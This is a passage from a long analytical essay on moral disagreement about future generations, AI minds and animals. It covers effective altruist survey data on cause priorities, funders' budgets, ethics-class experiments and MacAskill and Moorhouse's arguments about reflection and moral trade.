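People can also oppose such rights while caring about future generations. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations’ “Rights”*, argues that future generations can't hold rights now, because courts can't identify who holds them or say what they cover. A judge could accept this argument and still support strict laws against pollution. A survey that asked only about rights would rate that judge as less concerned than someone who likes the word "rights" but would oppose the laws.

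### Duties that come from ancestors

In some traditions, the case for caring about descendants starts with what living people received from their ancestors, rather than with what descendants will gain. The seventh-generation principle, which Law and colleagues used in their survey of Americans, is associated with the Haudenosaunee Confederacy of Indigenous nations in North America. Under a 1916 version of the Confederacy's founding law, leaders must consider the unborn, described as people whose faces are still beneath the ground. Many Haudenosaunee speakers add that people alive today were once somebody's seventh generation and have benefited from their ancestors' care.

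African philosophers have made a similar argument about land. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote that the most pressing duty people owe their ancestors is to leave the land in good condition for those who come later. The South African philosopher Kevin Behrens has developed the idea into an argument about the environment, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier generations looked after the land and passed it on.
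2. People alive now have benefited and owe their ancestors gratitude.
3. They can't return the benefit to the dead, but can honour them by looking after the land for their descendants.

This argument avoids a difficulty for person-affecting views. Suppose a government chooses a polluting energy policy that changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After 200 years, nobody alive would have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the duty is to ancestors, the policy is wrong whoever is born later, because the present generation has wasted what it received.

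The argument is weaker if earlier generations left the land ruined, because it is then less clear what their descendants owe them. It also gives no reason to have a larger population, since a small community can look after its inheritance as well as a large one. It does give a reason to avoid extinction, because someone has to receive what each generation passes on. Seven generations cover only 175 years at 25 years each, but every generation has the same duty to the next seven, so the duty has no fixed end.

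African thinkers disagree about how far into the future such concern traditionally extended. The Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti argued in *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969) that traditional African thought treats time as mainly past, with almost no distant future. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected this as a generalisation and pointed to ideas of the distant future in Akan, a Ghanaian language. Even if Mbiti was right about some communities, their members could still feel bound to pass on what they had received. These philosophers' accounts of traditions don't show how many Ghanaians or Kenyans would accept a higher tax to help people in 500 years.

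### AI minds outside the United States

There is much less evidence from outside the United States than from American surveys, which show that support for protecting sentient AI has fallen. In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed people in about 70 countries as part of its *Global Dialogues*. More than a third said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. This figure can't be compared with the 17% of Americans who think that some current AI is sentient, because a user can feel understood by a chatbot and still be sure that it feels nothing. Many of Loakman and Lin's mostly European respondents were sceptical about AI consciousness.

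Bartneck and colleagues (2007) found that American participants were the most positive about robots, and that Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype of Japan suggests. People often suppose that Japan would be especially welcoming to machine minds because, in Shinto tradition, natural objects have spirits. The study predates modern chatbots and measured attitudes to robots, and someone can feel warmly towards robots while thinking they have no moral status.

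Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists at the Vatican on October 30, 2026, that machines are "tools, not persons", and that giving them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. People harmed by an AI might then have to confront "a faceless entity", he said. According to *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), from AFPBB News, the Japanese service of the French news agency AFP, he also said that AI has no experiences or body and feels neither joy nor pain.

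The last claim is factual, and a computational functionalist would reject it, at least for some possible machines. The warning about responsibility would hold even if an AI could suffer. Suppose a hospital's AI gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug. If the AI were a legal person, its developer might argue that the patient should sue the AI, which may own nothing.

The Pope's concern about responsibility is a stronger objection to some kinds of legal status than to others. Lawmakers could keep developers liable for whatever their systems do, or forbid cruelty to sentient AIs without making them legal persons, as many countries do for animals. Corporations are legal persons, yet courts can hold directors responsible for some of what a corporation does, though its owners can usually lose no more than they invested. Someone could therefore fully share the Pope's concern and still want protection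 for an AI that feels pain.

His statement sets out a position for about 1.4 billion Catholics, but like *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 encyclical against artificial contraception, it does not measure their opinions.

### How much of the variation concerns values

Catholic teaching on children is the same everywhere, so it can't explain why 82% of people in the mostly Catholic Philippines accept a duty to have them, compared with 33% in Italy. Circumstances probably explain some of the difference, because children matter more to other people where families have to support the old. In King's College London's data, the six countries where people are least likely to accept a duty to have children (Sweden, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Norway) are among the seven where they are least likely to think that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their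 parents. In China, Indonesia, Nigeria and the Philippines, at least 83% accept this duty of care.

Belief in a duty to care for parents doesn't always go with belief in a duty to have children. In France, 73% think children should care for their parents, but only 23% think people have a duty to have children. The sociologist Christian Smith told the Institute for Family Studies that differences in care for parents probably come from a mix of historical religion, the strength of the welfare state and family traditions. The same factors may explain much of the variation in belief in a duty to have children.

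People's reasons for having children can combine values and circumstances. In interviews reported in *Using Vignettes to Gain Insights Into Social Norms*, people in South Sudan said that God wants them to have children and that families and clans need to continue. They also mentioned replacing people killed in war and having plenty of land. Someone with the same values in a peaceful, crowded country could want a small family.

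Beliefs about the world can also affect how many children people want. In *Factors Affecting Decision‐Making to Have Children in Iran*, one participant said that God provides for each child he grants. A parent who believes this has less reason to worry that another child will go hungry, so they might want more children than someone who doesn't believe it but cares just as much about their children's welfare.

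Some of the disagreement seems to be about values. European churchgoers are less accepting of childlessness than neighbours of similar age and education who live under the same laws and pension system. Younger and older Koreans also share laws and a pension system, yet they differ by more than 40 points, compared with 16 points between South Korea and Japan in Pew Research Center's survey. But these values are mostly about obligation, family and personal freedom. The surveys don't show whether Nigerians and Swedes would disagree about adding one happy person to an empty world, with no parents to support, clan to continue or pension system to fund. Caviola and colleagues have already asked Americans that question, and researchers could ask it in Nigeria and Sweden too.

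## The split among effective altruists over the long term and animals

When members of the public disagree, some may never have thought about the question before. That is less likely to explain disagreement among effective altruists, who belong to a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. They usually compare problems by how important, neglected and tractable each one is, and many have read the same arguments about extinction, poverty and factory farming. They still disagree about which of these should come first.

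Most members seem to care more about this shared method than about any particular cause. In a supplementary survey reported in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), most respondents said they were drawn more by the movement's ideas than by its causes. About 57% thought they would probably have joined even if the movement had done little for the causes that interested them most at the time.

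Members also change their minds. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of 1,944 respondents had a different main cause from when they joined. Of those who had switched, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and just over half now favoured the long-term future.

### How members would divide the resources

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey, run by Rethink Priorities. Ballan, in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, reports that around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70% said the same of global health and poverty. At least about 40% must therefore have given both causes such a rating, so many members don't back one and dismiss the other.

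Respondents also said what share of the movement's resources each type of cause should get. On average, they gave 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes that help humans, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10% to other causes. These averages add up to more than 100% because the analysts calculated each one from everyone who answered that item.

Individual answers varied widely. Each type of cause got everything from a few respondents and nothing from some others.

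Respondents who called their engagement with the movement "considerable" or "high" gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among the less engaged. The gap was wider for near-term human causes, which got 29.6% from the more engaged and 45.8% from the less engaged. Engagement predicted these answers much better than age, gender or student status did.

Highly engaged members may be more longtermist because longtermist arguments persuade people who spend more time with them, or because people who dislike longtermism become less involved. There is some evidence for both. Many members have switched to longtermist causes, and in 2019 disagreement over causes was the second most common reason members gave for losing interest in the movement. Since the survey reaches a larger proportion of highly engaged members than of others, the movement as a whole is probably less longtermist than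 the sample.

The result may also depend on how researchers define an active member. Another survey included only people who spent more than five hours a week working on a cause, and its respondents seemed lukewarm about longtermism. The survey's report, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, attributes the difference mainly to sampling.

### Two peaks

Since 2022, respondents have also said whether they agree that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. In 2022, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. "Somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" were each more common than the midpoint, so the answers had two peaks. They had two peaks again in 2024, with an average close to neutral.

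Another statement was that most of the expected value in the future comes from the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings. In 2022, 27% agreed and 43% disagreed. The 2024 answers peaked at "strongly disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree", so the main division seems to be between people who firmly reject the claim and people who are undecided, with committed believers a smaller group.

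### Changes since 2015

Global health was clearly the top-rated cause in the 2015 survey of effective altruists. Ratings of most causes rose until about 2020, but several then fell, including those of climate change and mental health. Only the ratings of AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since the survey first included them. By 2024, the rating of AI risks matched that of global health.

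Some of this could reflect a change in who answers, since highly engaged members made up 44% of respondents in 2019 and 55% in 2022. But if highly engaged members and the rest differ by about 9 points in how much they give to longtermist causes, as they did in 2024, that change would raise the overall average by only about 1 point. Moss also notes that ratings of AI risk rose among both more and less engaged members over those years.

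The questions have changed too:

- **The list of causes.** The 2018 survey added biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as separate items. The 2020 survey added "broad longtermism".
- **Rating or choosing.** In 2019, global poverty received the most "top priority" ratings, and people could give that rating to several causes. When the same survey made them choose one of five broad areas, the long-term future won with 41%.
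- **The statement of longtermism.** In 2020, 68.5% agreed with a statement of longtermism. The 46% in 2022 agreed with a new statement, so these figures don't show that a fifth of members lost faith in it.
- **Dividing resources.** In the supplementary survey of winter 2023–24, about 600 people divided resources among named causes such as AI risk and farmed animal welfare. In 2024, the options were broad categories such as "longtermist".

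AI risk and other existential risks together received 39.2% in the supplementary survey, compared with 35.0% for longtermist causes in 2024. The categories changed, so the difference is weak evidence of a decline. The two animal causes together received 23.8%, almost the same as the animal category in 2024.

As of early 2026, the EA Forum's list of published reports, *Effective Altruism Survey*, included no survey after 2024. The next survey may be hard to compare with earlier ones. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many people now join AI safety out of concern about AI itself, and that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. If those people stop answering the survey, the support it records for longtermist causes could fall without anyone changing their mind.

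### Where the disagreement comes from

Elsey and Moss found that four ideas tend to go together: longtermism, the importance of digital minds, comfort with low-probability but high-impact projects, and risk neutrality. A risk-neutral donor values a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives as much as saving 100 lives for certain. The correlations between these ideas ranged from 0.21 to 0.47. People who accepted them generally rated AI risk higher and global poverty lower.

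Agreement with longtermism correlated at about 0.46 with preferring longtermist causes to near-term ones. That is fairly strong for a single survey question, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's preferences. Comfort with low-probability projects predicted those preferences about equally well. Moss concludes that the split has more to do with how people handle evidence and uncertainty than with how much they care about the long term.

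This is plausible, but we can't tell from the survey how much population ethics contributes, because none of these items was about whether it is good to create happy people. The item on digital minds also combines several questions. Someone could reject it because they think computers will never feel anything, expect few digital minds to exist, or don't think adding happy minds makes the future better.

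In 2022, 66% of respondents were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects, but only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral if it made them more likely to achieve nothing. At least 29% were therefore comfortable with such projects but did not endorse risk neutrality.

Support for animal welfare was most closely linked to beliefs about ants. About 56% of respondents thought it more than 10% likely that ants can have good or bad experiences such as pain, and 32% thought it more than 50% likely. Both groups tended to give animal welfare a higher priority. Believing that ants have feelings may lead people to care about animals, or people who already care about animals may be more willing to believe it.

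A rough calculation shows how each of these disagreements can change which cause comes first. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, cites an estimate that bed nets against malaria save a year of human life for about $100. He also estimates that $1 spent persuading companies to stop using cages spares more than 200 hens. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, that dollar produces the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. At these rates, $1 million buys 10,000 years of human life or the equivalent of 100 million years of hen life.

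To add a longtermist cause, suppose that $1 million lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. This number is invented, and nobody knows the true one. Suppose also that a hen year counts for a tenth of a human year, and that if humanity survives, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, as in the Global Priorities Institute's example, each living for 70 years. The table shows the expected benefit of $1 million in human years, changing one assumption at a time.

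| Assumption changed | Preventing extinction | Helping hens | Bed nets | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 million | 10 million | 10,000 | Hens, extinction, nets |
| Animals: hens count for nothing | 7 million | 0 | 10,000 | Extinction, nets, hens |
| Population ethics: only people alive now count | 320 | 10 million | 10,000 | Hens, nets, extinction |
| Digital minds: they make the future population 1,000 times larger | 7 billion | 10 million | 10,000 | Extinction, hens, nets |
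| Small probabilities: ignore any below one in a million | 0 | 10 million | 10,000 | Hens, nets, extinction |
| Forecasts: the money lowers the risk by only one in a trillion | 7,000 | 10 million | 10,000 | Hens, nets, extinction |

The figure of 320 assumes that 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live.

Bed nets come first in this calculation only if the donor both thinks hens count for nothing and rejects the case for preventing extinction, whether because of population ethics, small probabilities or doubtful forecasts. Yet respondents in 2024 gave near-term human causes the largest average share. Some may hold both views, while others may distrust calculations like this one and prefer programmes whose effects researchers have measured directly.

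Modest disagreements about how much a hen matters can change whether helping hens ranks above preventing extinction, but not whether it ranks above providing bed nets. Bed nets would do more good only if a year of a hen's life counted for less than 1/10,000 of a year of a human's. Even at 0.002, the bottom of Rethink Priorities' 90% interval for a chicken's welfare range, helping hens would do 20 times as much good. Karnofsky also thinks the true value is unlikely to fall in the narrow range where the two causes would be about equally good.

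The table also shows that people can agree on the ranking for different reasons, so different evidence may be needed to change their minds. A donor who doubts the forecast might change their mind if researchers showed that safety work reduces the risk of extinction. The same research would matter much less to someone who counts only people alive now, unless it showed a very large reduction.

### Caring about AI risk for near-term reasons

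One reader of the 2024 results asked why AI risk is called a longtermist cause when so many people fear a disaster within ten years. Under the table's assumptions, spending $1 million on AI safety would save more lives in expectation than spending it on bed nets if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 32 million, even counting only people alive now. Someone who gives future people no weight could still rank AI first among causes that help humans.

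The 2022 answers suggest that many members do something like this. About 64% gave their highest rating, sometimes in a tie, to a cause that Elsey and Moss classed as longtermist, but only 46% agreed with the statement of longtermism. So at least about 18% put a "longtermist" cause first without agreeing that the long term matters most. Some may have been thinking of a pandemic or nuclear war in their own lifetime.

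Rethink Priorities replied that its 2024 report did not class AI risk as longtermist. It added that people who rated AI risk more highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category and less to near-term causes. However, the category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". Someone worried about an AI catastrophe in 2030 would probably choose it, so we can't infer much about their reasons from this.

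The other part of the reply is stronger. People who agreed with the separate statement of longtermism were much more likely to prioritise AI risk, so the two views are connected, but some people may still support AI safety only for the sake of those alive today. Their number may have grown since 2024. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did before, possibly within a few years.

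### The 2024 debate on animals and global health

From 7 to 13 October 2024, the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on whether it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health. Users could vote on a banner, explain their votes and write posts (Tremlett, 2024, *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week (Oct 7-13)*). On a scale from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree), the 564 votes averaged 0.70, in favour of animal welfare.

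An average vote of about 0.7 could arise if everyone voted 0.7, or if 41% voted 1 and everyone else voted 0.5, so it doesn't mean that 70% of voters took the animals' side.

One commenter on *Announcing Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* supported animal welfare, arguing that farmed animals suffer far more in total than humans do but receive much less funding. Another worried that nobody can predict the long-run effects of global health programmes, but accepted that this might also be true of programmes for animals.

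The vote can be consistent with the 2024 survey, where near-term human causes got 37% of resources and near-term animal causes got 24%, because the survey asked about the whole budget and the debate was about an extra $100 million. A comment on *The EA community still donates far more to global health causes* makes this point about an earlier survey. If global health gets $800 million and animals get $100 million, someone who wants global health to have 60% of the total would still give the next $100 million to animals.

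The voters also weren't a random sample. In *weeatquince's Quick takes* (2024), a Forum user suggested that animal advocates had more reason to take part because their field is short of money. Another user replied that global health is better known and should have attracted plenty of supporters. Highly engaged members, who may also be more likely to use the Forum, gave 26.1% to animals and 29.6% to near-term human causes in the survey, a much smaller gap than in the full sample.

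### How large funders divide their money

Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, the movement's dominant grant-maker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2016 he defended "worldview diversification", which means putting substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours one kind of giving.

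One of his arguments is that extra money for the same cause eventually achieves less. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the first $10 million spent on the best produces five units of good, compared with one unit for each of the others. Suppose also that ten times the money achieves only twice as much. Spending $100 million on the best worldview then produces 10 units, while dividing it equally produces 14: five from the best and one from each of the other nine.

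Diversifying stops being better in this example once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Some gaps in the table above are much larger. On its starting assumptions, helping hens does 1,000 times as much good as bed nets. Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews of roughly similar expected value, but he thinks these worldviews qualify once we allow for all our uncertainty, including doubts about expected-value calculations themselves. Someone who accepts the table's starting assumptions and trusts those calculations more than he does would have little reason to fund bed nets, but might still divide their money between hens and preventing extinction.

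His other main argument, which doesn't depend on comparing worldviews on a single scale, is based on a hypothetical agreement. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever gets the money should fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point where extra money achieves much less. The rich person would give up perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, but the others would gain a great deal by theirs. This is appealing as a compromise between living donors, but hens and future people can't take part in the negotiation, and including them might change the terms.

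In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money between a longtermist worldview and two near-term worldviews, one that counted only humans and another that gave animals significant weight. According to *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization*, judging every grant by a single measure would probably have put all the money behind one worldview. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least half of its available capital go to longtermist work.

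Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) reports that nearly $490 million of about $840 million in grants in 2025, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety. About $150 million went to global health and development. These totals are probably incomplete, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it directed more than $1 billion that year. According to the letter, the organization tries to make the last dollar do about as much good in each area, but some budget decisions still involve conflicts between worldviews.

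Spending on both AI and global health has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and related work in 2025 and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It reports that it also raised its 2026 commitment to the global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, though it calls this a one-off surge. Jacobin's comparison for 2025 is therefore a poor guide to the balance in 2026.

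Longtermism isn't the only reason for this spending on AI. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said the organization's early interest in AI came from a low probability of "a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A donor who cares only about people alive today could accept that reasoning.

Other funders diversify less. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI, though it used to support a wider range of causes. A few large donors provide most of the money, so these budgets are poor evidence of what ordinary members believe.

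## Testing whether reflection and argument narrow the disagreement

Effective altruists still disagree after reading many of the same arguments. But they chose what to read and whom to discuss it with, so we can't infer the arguments' effect from their disagreement. Researchers can test the effect experimentally by measuring people's views, randomly assigning some of them to read an argument, discuss it or take on a new role, and then measuring everyone's views again. The best experiments would also measure views months later and track people's behavior.

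People can all change their minds without moving closer together. Suppose half of a group answers 2 on a seven-point scale and half answers 4. If a debate moves everyone up by two points, the average rises from 3 to 5, but the two halves are as far apart as before. Researchers testing whether views converge therefore have to compare the spread of answers as well as the average.

### Teaching students about the ethics of eating meat

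In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided 1,143 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could also watch a video of factory farms. The other group had a similar class on giving to charity.

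Two of the researchers, Cokelet and Singer, expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel, who had found in earlier research that ethics professors behave no better than other professors, expected no detectable change.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

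This experiment had some weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and all the assistants who taught the class on meat were vegetarians. In a separate test with restaurant vouchers, 10% of each group chose a meal without meat.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian assistants. Among students who took the class, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%. It barely changed among those who hadn't. These figures come from only 113 of the 730 students, but the fall was similar whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian.

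The table shows how far students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Students | Share agreeing | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, charity class | 29% | −0.46 | 1.69 |
| First experiment, meat class | 43% | +0.12 | 1.65 |
| Second experiment, before the class | 37% | −0.15 | 1.66 |
| Second experiment, after the class | 54% | +0.48 | 1.61 |

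Students' opinions moved a lot but hardly converged. In the second experiment, the standard deviation fell by only about 3%. If you had picked two students at random, the chance that only one of them agreed with the statement would have been about 47% before the class and 50% after it.

The published test statistic implies that the changes in individual students' answers had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, more than twice the average change, so some students probably moved in the opposite direction.

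An experiment on population ethics might produce even less convergence. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose the topic of eating meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less, so they expected the arguments to push students one way. Strong arguments exist on both sides of whether it is good to create happy people, so a class on that question might leave students further apart.

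Even a one-sided reading can fail to persuade. The charity group read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards, they were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid such spending. They may have resented the argument, or realised from it how much they would have to give up.

It's also unclear how much the arguments changed what students ate. Opinions about meat only weakly predicted purchases. In the second experiment, students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical bought meat in 20% of their later purchases, compared with 26% for other students. Emotion or the example of other students may have contributed to the change. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who did so ranged from 5% to 79% across classes. In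 one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

The effect on purchases lasted at least several weeks in the first experiment. The pandemic prevented Schwitzgebel and colleagues from following the second group for a year, but they describe a study by Jalil and colleagues that followed 215 economics students for that long. Some of the students had a class on how meat affects the climate and health. Among those who had the class, the share of meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year.

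### Giving future people a representative

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested whether people choose differently when someone speaks for those who will live with the results. Groups of three Japanese university students chose between two sums of money to divide among themselves. Option A started at 3,600 yen and option B at 2,700 yen, but each time a group chose A, both options fell by 900 yen for the groups that followed. Every group could get 2,700 yen if all of them chose B, but if they all chose A, the fifth would get nothing.

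In some groups, one member was told to negotiate for the later groups, although that member's pay still depended on their own group's choice. These groups chose B 60% of the time, compared with 28% for groups without a representative.

The effective sample is smaller than 60 because the groups' decisions weren't independent. The groups formed 12 chains of five, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The 12 groups that went first had no earlier choices to see. Among them, five of the seven with a representative chose B, compared with one of the five without.

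Representatives also seem to have influenced the other members. About 54% of those members favoured B by the end of the discussion, compared with 28% of people in groups without a representative. But disagreement also increased. The table shows how many members of each group favoured B just before the decision, for the 57 groups where the researchers could determine this.

| Members favouring B | Groups without a representative | Groups with a representative |
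|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 9 |
| One | 0 | 5 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 7 | 16 |

Every group without a representative ended up unanimous, while seven of the 32 groups with one remained split. The unanimous groups had usually agreed to take money from people who weren't in the room. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that it is right, especially if the people who would object can't take part.

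Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have behaved as they thought their professors wanted. Participants could also see members of later groups in the waiting room, which nobody can do with people who will live in 200 years. The instructions didn't mention generations, so the results may show more about fairness to other students than about concern for the distant future.

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, one of the researchers, had proposed this kind of representation before the experiment. Saijo (2019) reports in *Future Design* that the idea was first used in practice in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used the perspective of people in 2050 in a deliberative experiment on rice policy, described in *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*.

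There is less evidence on arguments for longtermism. Every respondent to the survey for MacAskill's book was given a passage in favour of longtermism, so there was no comparison group. Coleman and colleagues used a comparison group to test a lesson on weighing probabilities, and the lesson left people's priorities unchanged. A better test would give a random half of participants the best case for longtermism and the best reply to it, then offer everyone a real choice between charities a year later.

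A public forum on AI minds would also need a comparison group. In 2026, fewer Americans said that sentient AIs deserve respect than in 2021, and organisers who surveyed only attendees might mistake a trend like that for an effect of the discussion.

### Whether people would agree after much more reflection

None of these experiments lasted longer than a year. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if people could reflect for far longer, with help from AI that reasons better than any philosopher. They think most people would still not both agree on the best use of future resources and be motivated to pursue it. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements could lose much of it.

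People already agree on many goods, such as health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different values can want them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only satisfying preferences both want to cure malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to create beings in constant bliss who have hardly any preferences, and the second might consider this almost worthless. Similarly, economists and philosophers recommend about the same discount rate for different reasons, and would stop agreeing if economic growth stopped.

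MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people have barely begun to reflect. Two people who start walking from the same spot will still be close together after 10 metres, whichever way they go, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. If moral views wander at random, the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart.

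But this model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the same view, which is the point in dispute. If good arguments do pull them together, the gap could stop growing or even shrink. The students who learned about meat moved in the same direction on average, which suggests some shared influence, but the researchers had chosen a topic where they expected one.

The essay mainly argues that if there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, they might seem so strange or demanding that people would avoid learning them or would ignore them. If there are no such facts, it argues, people with different starting points have little reason to end up with the same views. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, and on which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. The argument is more convincing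 if there are no moral facts, because otherwise it relies on a guess about how strange they would seem.

Greater wealth may not make people more generous, although a common reply is that it will once they are rich enough to have everything they want for themselves. Forethought points out that billionaires have about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. People might also find new selfish uses for vast wealth, such as collecting galaxies.

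In a discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader, OscarD, objected that a few people who sincerely look for moral truth could gradually influence everyone else. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better views are also more persuasive, and that bad ideas may spread more easily. OscarD answered that the truth-seekers would still have some influence in the right direction, even if true views were no more persuasive than false ones. That seems right, but a weak influence might take centuries to work, and people could make irreversible decisions about resources long before then.

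### A compromise in numbers

People who never agree might still be able to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of environmentalists who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth, and the utilitarians could have distant galaxies.

A hypothetical calculation shows why environmentalists and totalists could both get nearly everything they want. Suppose the two groups divide all the resources humanity can ever reach, and each scores the result from 0 to 100 by its own standards.

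- The totalists' score equals their percentage share, because twice the resources can support twice as many happy people.
- The environmentalists' score is 100 × s / (s + 0.01), where s is their percentage share. It rises quickly at first and then levels off, because a tiny share is enough to protect most of what they care about.

| Environmentalists' share | Environmentalists' score | Totalists' score |
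|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 99.9 |
| 1% | 99.0 | 99 |
| 10% | 99.9 | 90 |
| 50% | 99.98 | 50 |
| 100% | 99.99 | 0 |

If the groups fought, and each had a 50% chance of taking everything, each could expect a score of about 50. If they instead agreed to give the environmentalists 1%, both would score 99. Compared with fighting, the environmentalists gain from any share above about 0.01%, and the totalists gain as long as they keep more than half.

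If each group securely owned half of the resources, the environmentalists would lose about one point by giving up all but 1%, so they would want something in return, such as first choice of location. The totalists could easily offer this, since they don't care which galaxies they get.

Two groups have much less to gain from a deal if both their scores grow in proportion to their resources. If one wants to fill galaxies with pleasure and the other with wisdom, their scores add up to 100 however they divide the resources. An equal split gives each group 50, the same as an even fight but without the risk and destruction. They could do better if the same resources served both aims, for example by creating beings who are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that more groups will have such open-ended aims in a very rich future, because people will already have satisfied the desires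 that have diminishing returns.

### When one group's good is the other's evil

The environmentalists in this example didn't mind what the totalists did in distant galaxies. Suppose we replace them with a group that needs just as small a share for itself but also cares about suffering everywhere. The totalists plan to create vast populations in which 99% of people are happy and 1% are miserable, which they consider very good overall. The other group thinks happy lives can't make up for miserable ones, and subtracts two points for every 1% of resources the totalists use.

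| Outcome | Group opposed to suffering | Totalists |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed group takes everything | 100 | 0 |
| Totalists take everything | −200 | 100 |
| Even fight (expected score) | −50 | 50 |
| Opposed group gets 1% | −99 | 99 |
| Opposed group gets 25% | −50 | 75 |
| Equal split | 0 | 50 |

The deal that gave both groups 99 points now leaves the opposed group worse off than a fight would. That group would accept a deal only if it got more than about 25% of the resources, and it would want most of that share only to keep it from the totalists. Some deals are still better for both groups than fighting, but none gives both nearly what they want. If the opposed group cared only about preventing miserable lives, every gain for the totalists would be a loss for it, and no split would be better for both groups than an even fight.

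The groups could make the original deal work by changing what the totalists create. If the totalists could prevent all the misery by creating 3% fewer people, they would score about 96 with 99% of the resources, and the opposed group would score 99 again. This wouldn't satisfy anyone who also objects to the happy lives. But most people probably wouldn't need this concession, since the average participant in Caviola and colleagues' experiments required only about three happy people for each miserable one.

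A group that hates suffering is also vulnerable to threats, because someone could threaten to create miserable beings unless the group hands over its resources. Forethought warns that if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, even a few carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value. For example, if resources used to create suffering do 100 times as much harm as they could otherwise do good, using 1% of them that way would cancel out an otherwise perfect future. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups could agree on a stable legal system to prevent such threats.

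Trade also requires that many groups have some power. In the first example, a guaranteed 1% of resources is worth 99 points to the environmentalists, but a 1% chance of controlling everything is worth only about one point. So they should strongly prefer a world where power is widely shared to one where a single randomly chosen group rules. Even in a democracy, a majority could ban something that a minority values highly.

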